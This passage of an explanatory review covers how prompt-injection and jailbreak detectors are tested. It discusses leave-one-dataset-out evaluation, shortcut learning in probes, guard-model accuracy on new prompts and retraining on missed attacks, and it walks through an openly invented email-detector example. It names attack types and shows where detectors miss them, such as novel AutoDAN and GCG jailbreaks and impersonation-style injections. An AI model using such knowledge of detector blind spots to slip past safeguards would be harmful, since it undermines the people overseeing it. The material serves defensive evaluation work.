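These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but they are much smaller than the falls in accuracy, which reach 25 points. Fomin did not tune exhaustively, and training against a second classifier gave unstable results, so a better version of that training might help more.

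The first remedy did harm. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions that Fomin removed. Removing those directions improved detection by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help identify attacks. In InjecAgent, for example, instructions inside tool outputs are both the dataset's format and the way the attack works.

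Even a detector without shortcuts would do worse on new datasets if they contained attack techniques unlike any in its training data. LODO measures the combined effect of shortcuts and unfamiliar techniques and cannot separate them.

A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the language model to classify the input, then took the activations at the end of that instruction. In LODO tests, this raised the average AUROC over nine attack datasets by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no mention of attacks, worked about as well. Both authors work for Zenity, so this is not an independent replication, and they do not claim to have closed the gap.

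### Controlled tests for shortcuts

Experiments that change one property of a text at a time give clearer evidence of shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of attacks and one set of harmless instructions. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the attacks with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench flagged 79.4% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased these versions, the probe flagged only 4.0%. The meaning was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

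Classifiers that count single words and word pairs did nearly as well as the probes on familiar sources. Their accuracies were between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, which suggests that surface wording is enough to separate these datasets.

The probes missed most attacks from unseen sources. One on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on texts from its training sources, but it caught 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. When trained on a different set of attacks, it caught 7.5% and 15.2%. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on the second set, caught less than 1% of either benchmark.

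This test is harsher than LODO because each probe was trained on a single attack collection. The near-total failures may have occurred because the second training set consisted of questions, while the harmless examples were mostly instructions. AdvBench's requests are also phrased as instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would pass them as harmless. The experiment shows that probes can learn such shortcuts, but a detector trained on many sources may depend on them much less.

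Li and colleagues provide similar evidence for chat models fine-tuned to resist injections. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The results show what this type of training can teach, but not how often a separate detector makes the same mistake.

The evidence that a question's position affects refusals is strong. Besides the Llama 3 result described earlier, the Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of harmless exam questions that came first in a prompt and 89.6% of those that came second. Without this training, Mistral refused 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. With five questions in each prompt, a Mistral model trained with StruQ refused questions more often the later they came.

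Trigger words had a much smaller effect on the fine-tuned models than on some of the separate detectors:

| Model | Refusals, ordinary harmless prompts | Refusals, prompts with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% |

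Only two of the separate detectors, from Protect AI and Lakera, match the paper's claim that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points, and each prompt in that test contained three trigger words. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest increase was about 16 points, and one model refused none of the 113 prompts.

The evidence that unfamiliar topics lower accuracy is weak. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on exam questions, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, and they attribute this to topics missing from the training data. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. For three of the four fine-tuned models, the accuracies are also within about a tenth of a percentage point of the averages from the position experiment. Refusals of the second question could therefore explain much of the loss,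 even if topic had no effect.

### Tests of other detectors

In *Prompt-Injection Classification*, a small replication by one person, Behring (2026) trained several detectors on direct injections from deepset, Gandalf, Mosscap and HackAPrompt, leaving out each source in turn. A fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small pretrained language model, caught 93.4% of attacks from familiar sources and 62.5% from the source left out. A simple classifier on the unmodified ModernBERT caught 84.9% and 64.1%, respectively. The familiar and left-out sources contain the same general type of attack, so these results are the part of the study most comparable with Fomin's.

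In Behring's more dramatic result, the fine-tuned detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.38, worse than chance, on a mixture of other datasets. Much of this drop comes from the choice of test. Of the 412 attacks, 300 are harmful requests rather than injections, and nearly half of the 689 harmless texts come from NotInject and were designed to resemble attacks. A detector that had learned to recognize only injections could let the harmful requests through, flag some of the NotInject texts and get a very low AUROC.

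False alarms can also rise on new sources. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests detectors trained on one jailbreak dataset and run on another, and reports mean false positive rates of 47.3% for one detector and 32.6% for a second. The second detector missed more attacks (26.1% compared with 16.7%), so its lower false positive rate alone does not show that it generalized better.

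Detection does not always fall when a type of attack is left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, by leaving out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard still caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. But the four families share the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector could have succeeded by flagging anything unlike that pool. LODO prevents this by also holding out harmless sources.

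### Newly written prompts

Outsiders can't run LODO on a released detector, because they can't retrain it without one of its sources. They can instead test it on new prompts they write themselves, which the developers could not have used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested a range of guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most striking drop was in Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

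Accuracy exaggerates some of these falls because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A model that passes nearly every prompt will get most of the harmless ones right, so its accuracy will be much higher on the public set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both.

The detection rates are rough calculations from Young's overall figures. Each rate for the new prompts is a range covering every possible result on the 10 harmless ones.

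| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
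| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall in detection is real and very large. Llama Guard 3-8B's accuracy dropped by 26 points, but its detection shows no clear fall. It caught only about a fifth of the attacks in either set. The calculation uses Young's totals of 935 attacks and 510 harmless prompts, which fit the other results, although the paper's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts.

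Young suggests that the guard models may have trained on the public prompts or adapted to their style, but acknowledges that the comparison cannot prove it. The new prompts are also a different kind of attack. Many present a request as business, research or security work, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get access to a database. A detector that reads only the message can't tell an impostor from a real vendor. Young also wrote the new prompts to get past guard models, so they could be harder even for a detector that had never encountered either set.

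Detection and false-positive rates on the new prompts are a better basis for choosing a detector than how little its performance falls, which Young recommends as the main criterion. A detector that flagged prompts at random would have no fall in its detection rate. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest fall in accuracy, but it caught only about half of the attacks in both sets and wrongly flagged or failed to clear about a third of the harmless prompts.

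### When LODO is too kind or too harsh

LODO understates the fall on new attacks when the remaining datasets closely resemble the one left out. Fomin tested this by removing whole categories:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

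For harmful requests, most of a probe's apparent ability to handle a new source depended on having a similar dataset in training. AdvBench and HarmBench produce very similar activations, so training a probe on one partly prepares it for the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the related datasets from training made little difference overall. Removing BIPIA and InjecAgent raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 9.9 points, so more training examples from a category do not always help.

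Duplicates between datasets have a similar effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these texts were harmless, but a probe can still learn from copies of texts that are in the dataset LODO leaves out, which makes the measured false-positive rate slightly too low.

LODO underestimates a detector's performance when it leaves out data that any sensible developer would include. A company that builds an email assistant has plenty of ordinary emails to train on, so the 17.4% FPR on Enron overstates the false alarm rate it should expect. Leaving out a dataset unlike any real traffic can also produce a fall that matters little in practice. For instance, few applications receive mostly attempts to extract a password.

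An unrealistic dataset can also be too easy. The probe's 98.9% detection rate on InjecAgent is weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks in a working application's tool outputs if those are longer and messier than InjecAgent's templates. LODO uses fixed prompts, so it does not measure how well a detector works against attackers who adapt to it.

The average also depends on the choice of datasets. Fomin's probe correctly classified 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca, another collection of harmless instructions, when each was held out of training. Adding more collections like these would raise the average LODO accuracy, but the detector would catch no more attacks.

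## Does adding the missed prompts to the training data solve the problem?

When a detector misses attacks, a developer can label them as attacks, add them to the training data and retrain the detector. The developer can also add prompts that the detector wrongly flagged, labeled as harmless. Retraining usually fixes the errors on those prompts and often on close variants. Its effect on other prompts is much less predictable, and in some experiments the detector did worse on them.

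### The case for quick repairs

Attackers reuse jailbreaks that work, so a detector that learns a popular one can stop everyone who copies it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 76 jailbreak templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. A template is a reusable text with a gap for any harmful request. Votes moved from one template to another during 2023, and a few popular ones probably accounted for much of the use at any time.

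New attacks are also often modified versions of old ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for defending models through fast updates, points out that attackers have broken even strong defenses within hours of release. It suggests that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

Updating the detector quickly matters because an attack succeeds more often before the update than after it. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 100 times a day for 90 days, and the detector misses every use before the update and 6% afterward. With an update after two days, the jailbreak succeeds 728 times, 200 before the update and 528 after. With an update after 30 days, it succeeds 3,360 times, and with no update, 9,000 times.

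Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning has limits. Somebody has to notice the attack first, for example through monitoring or a program that pays people to report jailbreaks. The approach also suits misuse in which each failure does little harm or the attacker needs many exchanges with the model. An update two days later is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### Repairing one attack family can weaken others

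MTK, which scores a prompt by comparing it with reference prompts, missed nearly all SAA attacks on Llama-3. To try to fix this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts from the collection the originals came from. After each change they refitted the detector and reset its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) on real users' prompts.

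The table gives detection rates, each averaged over three sets of references. "Others" is the mean for the remaining eleven attack families.

| Model | SAA, original | SAA, control | SAA, repaired | Others, original | Others, control | Others, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
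| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the repair eliminated the SAA misses but lowered detection of the other families by about six or seven percentage points. The control had almost no effect on those two models, so the drop came from changing the kind of reference, not from swapping prompts in itself. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell as much in the control as in the repair, so that drop can't be attributed to the SAA references.

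The repair failed on Mistral. The small change in SAA detection means little, because a new random draw of ordinary references could move it anywhere from 0% to 100% on this model. The collapse on the other families is harder to dismiss, because it recurred in two variants of the experiment, with means of 12.0% and 13.8%.

MTK's design helps explain these side effects, because new references can change the scores of all prompts, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold. A detector better able to learn separate rules for separate attacks might lose less. The experiment also kept the number of references fixed, so the repaired detector had 200 fewer ordinary malicious examples than the control. A developer who added the SAA prompts without removing anything might avoid some of the loss.

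On Llama-3, the average over all twelve families rose from 72.0% to 75.0%, because a gain of almost 100 points on one family outweighed losses on the other eleven. Reporting only the average would have hidden those losses.

### Retraining on known false alarms

Shire and Kim tried the corresponding fix for harmless prompts. They wrote 419 hard benign prompts with security-related language, added them to the 27,093 training texts and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT. The new prompts did not overlap with the test sets. They trained each detector five times with the new prompts and five times without them, and averaged the results.

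| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FPR, prompts written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, public security-related prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| FPR, both sets of harmless prompts | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| F1, medicine, law, finance and code | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

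DeBERTa's false alarms on the 600 prompts written for the benchmark fell from about 289 to fewer than one, but on the 872 prompts from public corpora they fell only from about 274 to 270. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate on the public prompts fell seven points to 39%, but the drop varied so much between training runs that it could be chance (p = 0.13).

This is overfitting to known false alarms. The 419 additions and the 600 test prompts are different texts, so the detectors did not simply memorize the answers. But both sets were written for the same project to imitate attacks without being attacks. The detectors apparently learned that prompts in this style are harmless, but very little about harmless mentions of security in general. Shire and Kim did not examine which features changed, so exactly what the detectors learned from the new prompts is unknown.

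Neither the threshold nor the number of added prompts explains the result. When Shire and Kim ran the original detectors at the retrained detectors' thresholds, the overall FPR on hard benign prompts stayed near its old level. They also repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added prompts and found no consistent fall in the FPR on public prompts.

The combined FPR fell by about half mainly because 41% of the prompts in the two sets resemble the additions.

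Hard benign prompts from public corpora might work better as training data, but Shire and Kim did not test this. A fair test would measure the FPR on a corpus left out of training.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A detector in use can learn only from prompts that already exist, but a random split can put prompts into training that are newer than the ones in the test. Suppose a jailbreak template first appears in October and users submit it 40 times by December. If a random split puts 80% of the data into training, the detector will train on about 32 of those uses and be tested on the other eight. A detector in use would have had no examples when the template appeared. A time-ordered split uses prompts from before a certain date for training and later ones for testing. The test then also includes later harmless prompts, which can change as people find new uses for chatbots.

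Piet and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. To simulate use, they drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, at ten templates a day. On average, half of the draws favored templates with many votes, and the rest favored those gaining votes fastest. Most of the other jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabeled these by hand. They added a different harmful request to each template that came without one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing requests. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

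They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of prompts, then compared three detectors. The first was not retrained. The second was retrained every week on all earlier prompts with correct labels. The third was also retrained weekly, but used its own verdicts as labels for all prompts after the first month.

| Detector | Detection rate at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
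| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4.2% to 0.3%. Without retraining, the detector's performance declined slowly, and it still caught 94.5% of attacks in the final month.

A detector can improve by training on its own verdicts when attacks change gradually, because it still catches most slightly altered jailbreaks, and training on those helps it catch the next alteration. But a missed attack goes into the next training set labeled as harmless, so the method can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

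Retraining a detector on its own labels does not reliably help. When the researchers started with one week of labeled data instead of a month, the detector retrained this way caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% FPR, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained on correct labels. When they started with a month of labels but retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, it caught 97.8%, also less than without retraining. They ran these variations only once, so differences of half a point could be chance.

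The 99.7% applies mostly to familiar attacks. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat use only 76 templates, an average of 39 times each, so the detector had usually trained on a template after its first few appearances. The detection rate during the first week of each template's use would better measure how the detector handles new attacks. Nearly all the attacks come from jailbreak websites and nearly all the harmless prompts from WildChat, so the detector may also have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

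Piet and colleagues also tested the detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods that were absent from the data. It caught 9% of the prompts made with AutoDAN and 12% of those made with GCG. The 2,800 prompts combined 32 AutoDAN texts and 24 GCG texts with 50 requests each, so they contain far fewer than 2,800 independent attacks. Even so, both detection rates are far below 99.7%.

To find such attacks, the researchers built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. If the model's answer is harmful, the monitor separates the template from the request, tries the template with ten other harmful requests on a small model and flags it if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. At a 1% FPR, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks in the dataset and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer. This is worse than the retrained detector, but the monitor caught 40% of the AutoDAN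 prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. Unlike a detector that labels its own data, a monitor like this can supply missed attacks for the next round of training.

### Learning from one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues measured how well a fix based on a handful of examples works against other attacks. They made three sets of attacks with each of six jailbreak strategies. The first set supplied training examples, the second tested the same strategy on different harmful requests, and the third tested a modified version of the strategy, again on different requests.

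One example isn't enough to train a classifier, so they asked a language model to write 1,000 prompts that imitate the examples of each strategy but make different requests. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the examples, the imitations and an equal number of harmless WildChat prompts. With one example per strategy, the attacks' average success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions of them.

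Adding 1,000 imitations per strategy reduced the attack success rate, averaged over both test sets, from about 12% to about 1.3%. The original examples were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that varied training data helps a detector recognize more than the exact prompts it was shown.

In another, narrower defense, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks and their imitations, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted a pattern. This cut the success rate of the same strategies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on modified versions than fine-tuning did.

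For these figures, Peng and colleagues counted the attacks that reached the model and produced a harmful answer, so the figures are not detection rates at a fixed FPR. They set the fine-tuned detector's threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data matched the original system's. Refusals of separate WildChat prompts rose only slightly. They caution that the detector had trained on other WildChat prompts, so familiarity with that source may partly explain the small increase.

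The modified attacks were also variants of strategies that the detector had learned. No strategy was left out of training entirely, whereas the hardest version of leave-one-dataset-out testing leaves out a whole category. The results therefore support using quick repairs against variants, but the low AutoDAN and GCG rates in *JailbreaksOverTime* suggest that detectors may miss methods unrelated to any in the training data.

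### Generating variety from written rules

A developer can also generate varied training data before any particular attack appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic whose training data start from a constitution, a written description of which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible. A language model generates examples based on these rules, and the developers add altered versions of those examples and large pools of harmless prompts and answers. When a new danger arises, they can change the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect attacks.

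Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this design and its successors by asking people to find one jailbreak method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of details. An answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of those details as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

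| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The first two systems had thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, as did the third system's stronger classifier when used alone.

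The rate in the second row is less than half that in the first, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable per query, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the second system. Testers also differ in skill, and the payments and questions changed for the third system. The number of queries needed to find a vulnerability is therefore a rough measure of coverage. It is better than a fixed collection in one respect, because the testers could respond to the defense. Some people outside the paid program found methods that worked on all the questions against the third system.

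Cunningham and colleagues got the better result in the second row by letting their standard prompt classifier read the model's answer as well, not by adding missed prompts. They gave the classifier no special training for the new task. A detector can miss an attack because it lacks information, and more examples of the same kind of input may then help very little.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on a final version, which also uses probes inside the guarded model. None of them found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an undefended model. To estimate false refusals, the researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of this traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% reported for the 2025 system.

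A flag rate is not quite an FPR, because some flagged exchanges may be real attacks. But if π is the share of attacks in the traffic,

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

When attacks are rare, the FPR can be at most slightly above 0.05%. The two flag rates come from different periods and possibly different mixes of traffic, so differences between the users could explain part of the improvement.

These tests are evidence that the system as a whole works, but they don't show how much the generated data helped. Measuring that would require training the same classifier once on collected attacks and once on generated ones, then comparing the two on attacks unlike those in either set. The tests also cover only one dangerous subject, and a rule about weapons is much easier to write than a rule for telling a malicious instruction in an email from a legitimate one.

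### What happens to a prompt after its repair

Once a developer trains a detector on a missed prompt, the detector's result on that prompt no longer measures how well it catches unfamiliar attacks. The developer has to remove the prompt from the test set, along with its rewordings and near duplicates. But removing only the missed prompts creates a new bias. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks and the developer moves the 100 misses to the training data, even the old detector would score 100% on the remaining test, because it had already caught every attack left in it.

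A better method is to divide the prompts before looking at any errors, keeping related prompts together. The developer reads the misses in one half, uses them to retrain the detector, and leaves the other half alone. If each half has 500 attacks and the original detector catches 90% of them, it will miss about 50 in the untouched half. If the retrained detector catches 30 of those and still catches all the attacks it caught before, its detection rate on that half rises to 96%. The improvement then extends to other attacks from the same sources, though not necessarily to attacks from new sources.

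The missed prompts are still useful in a regression set, a collection of past failures that the developer runs after every update to check that they stay fixed. Programmers likewise keep a test for every bug they fix.

| Set | Contents | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Repaired misses and false alarms, plus prompts the detector already handled correctly | Old errors have not returned |
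| Variant test | New versions of repaired attacks, kept out of training | The repair covers more than the exact prompts |
| Generalization test | Attacks and harmless texts from sources absent from training | The detector handles some unfamiliar material |

A detector should pass nearly everything in its regression set, and the developer should investigate each failure. The pass rate does not estimate a detection rate, because the developer chose prompts that had caused errors before and trained on many of them. A generalization test measures the share of prompts the detector misses, and some misses are expected.

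Retraining can shift all of a detector's scores, so before running any of these sets, the developer should reset the threshold so that the FPR on separate harmless prompts matches the old detector's. Otherwise a repair may appear to work only because the new detector flags more prompts of every kind. The regression set also needs prompts from every attack family that the detector already catches. If Tehabsim and colleagues had checked only SAA prompts after their repair on Llama-3, they would have missed the loss on the other eleven families.

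## How should a test be run so that its numbers can be trusted?

A test result is easier to trust if the testers made each decision before seeing any score that could influence it. They should settle the scope, labels, groups and slices first, then set the threshold, and only then count how many attacks the detector catches.

Suppose a company has an assistant that reads employees' email, and its developers are building a detector for prompt injections in incoming messages. All figures for this detector are invented.

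### Scope, labels and groups

The developers first write down which attacks and which traffic the test covers. Without a written scope, they could later drop an attack type because the detector handled it badly. The detector should flag English and German emails whose text contains instructions aimed at the assistant. Images, attachments and requests typed by employees are out of scope. The company receives 50,000 emails a day and the support team can check about 50 blocked ones, so the false-positive rate (FPR) may be at most 0.1%.

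The scope also determines which labels are right. Piet and colleagues wanted jailbreaks that work with any harmful request. JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites, has 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks from the period they studied, but only 938 fitted their definition. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose, which another test might reasonably count as attacks.

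Wrong labels among the harmless texts distort results most when the FPR budget is small. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in the WildChat data they had planned to use as harmless prompts, and removing them left 19,650 prompts. If they had kept the jailbreaks, a detector that correctly flagged all 54 and made no mistakes would have had a measured FPR of 0.27%, well over a 0.1% budget. They found the 54 by reading 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a language model. This search doesn't favor any detector, though it misses jailbreaks that failed on that model.

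An audit should look for malformed texts as well as wrong labels. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting errors among the malicious reference prompts that MTK uses with Llama-2. Across 50 random draws of references, MTK tended to rank SAA attacks better when the draw contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts made the ranking worse, so part of MTK's apparent performance on SAA came from faulty data.

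The email developers have 6,000 attacks from six sources and 80,000 harmless emails from volunteers. They read 300 randomly chosen attacks and find that 24 contain no instruction to the assistant. If the full set has the same 8% error rate, a perfect detector would appear to miss 8% of the attacks. Nearly all of the 24 come from one source, so the developers relabel that source by hand, which leaves 5,500 attacks.

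Next the developers group copies and rewordings of the same email, because splitting first would put versions of it on both sides of the split. The 5,500 attacks form 2,580 groups. They assign 860 whole groups to the test and keep one email from each. Attacks by the same person can also belong in one group. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They used only red-teamers whose work had never been in the training data.

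The developers then choose the slices before scoring the detector, since anyone who chooses them afterward can look for a division that makes the results look better. They use one slice for each of three kinds of English attack and one for all German attacks.

Testers also decide how many times to train the detector and which copy to test. The released version of MTK has a fixed random seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran about 50 seeds per model and found that the released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Arbitrarily picked seeds would rank that high less than one time in a million. They draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but they recommend reporting results over several seeds.

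### Threshold, freeze and scoring

The developers set the threshold on 30,000 of the volunteers' harmless emails, which they keep out of training and testing. They allow false alarms on at most 0.1% of these emails, or 30, which gives a threshold of 0.81. They use real emails because a threshold set on curated instructions could flag far too much real mail.

They then freeze the detector and record the model version, the threshold and how the software splits long emails, because changing any of these can change the verdicts. Even then, small settings can still end up being chosen on the test set. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two classifiers using the weights that let the fewest test-set attacks through. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the choice probably made little difference there, but they should have made it on other data.

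The developer then tests the frozen detector on three kinds of attack. The untouched test set measures how well it handles new attacks from familiar sources. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing measures how well it handles attacks from unfamiliar sources. Each round of LODO retraining took minutes for Fomin's probes, but retraining a large fine-tuned model for every source can take too much compute. A developer who can't run every round can hold out one or two sources chosen in advance.

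The last kind is attacks that appeared later. The developers train only on attacks reported up to March and score the detector on those first reported between April and June. The dates matter because detection can decline over time, as it did for the detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained.

### A trial on live traffic

Before the detector blocks anything, the developers run it on live traffic and only record its decisions. This trial, often called a shadow deployment, can show that a threshold is too strict or too lenient. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection. On the company's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, rates that differ by almost a factor of two. Both could have used lower thresholds and still refused no more than 0.1% of that traffic.

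A live trial can also catch a systematic mistake before it affects users. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's output for signs of fabricated content rather than attacks. On its first live run, a rule against repetitive text flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then flagged nothing for 26 days. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect fabricated content, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have the same record.

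In its first week, the email detector flags 700 of 350,000 messages. Reviewers find that 14 are attacks and 686 are harmless, an FPR of 0.2%, twice the budget. Many of the false alarms are automatic notices such as "please disregard our previous message", which were rare in the volunteers' mailboxes. The developers raise the threshold to 0.93, at which the detector would have flagged only 350 of that week's harmless emails, and freeze it again.

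They can keep using the same test attacks because they chose the new threshold from live emails, without looking at the attack scores. But the new threshold lowers detection of requests that imitate a colleague from 64% to 56%.

Over the next three weeks, the detector flags 1,150 of 1,050,000 emails. Forty of the flagged emails are attacks and the other 1,110 are false positives, so the FPR is 0.106%. The developers can measure missed attacks much less precisely. If they read 1,000 random unflagged emails and find no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged emails that are attacks is 0.3%, so the detector could still have missed about 3,000 attacks.

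An average over live traffic can also hide a problem that affects a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A system that refuses 0.05% of all traffic could refuse a much larger share of chemists' questions.

### The table to publish

The developers publish the following table. Its figures are invented, like all the others for this detector.

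| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.93 for all emails | |
| Calibration data | 350,000 live emails, first week of trial | |
| Target FPR | 0.1% | |
| Achieved FPR, next three weeks (1,050,000 emails) | 0.106% | 0.100–0.112% |
| FPR, harmless emails that resemble attacks (500) | 6.2% | 4.4–8.7% |
| Detection, explicit overrides in English (400) | 94.0% | 91.2–95.9% |
| Detection, requests imitating a colleague in English (250) | 56.0% | 49.8–62.0% |
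| Detection, altered or invisible characters in English (60) | 85.0% | 73.9–91.9% |
| Detection, all attacks in German (150) | 74.0% | 66.4–80.4% |
| Detection, attacks first reported after training data ended (120) | 55.0% | 46.1–63.6% |
| Detection under LODO, six sources | 88%, 79%, 71%, 58%, 49%, 34% (mean 63%) | Too few sources |
| Known gaps | Attachments, images, other languages, attackers who adapt, missed attacks in live traffic | |

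The pooled detection rate of 79% on the 860 test attacks would hide the weakness against emails that imitate a colleague. The individual LODO results are more useful than their mean because they show that detection on a new source could range from good to poor. Each retrained detector in the LODO test has its own threshold, set on the same live emails. The interval for the achieved FPR is probably too narrow, since many emails come from the same senders and templates.

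### The Gate AI report

In the Gate AI report of May 2026, Goehausen and Sousa follow several of these steps when they test their company's detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They use one threshold for every benchmark, so they can't improve the headline result by tuning the threshold to each one. They repeat their five-fold cross-validation with near duplicates kept in the same fold. Where competitors have published an FPR, they compare detectors at that same rate. They also give confidence intervals and list what they did not test, including images, speech, very long documents and attackers who adapt. With the threshold set to keep the FPR within 1%, they report a detection rate of 95.4% and an F1 of 97.4%.

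That F1 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the prompts are attacks. If a share *p* of the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

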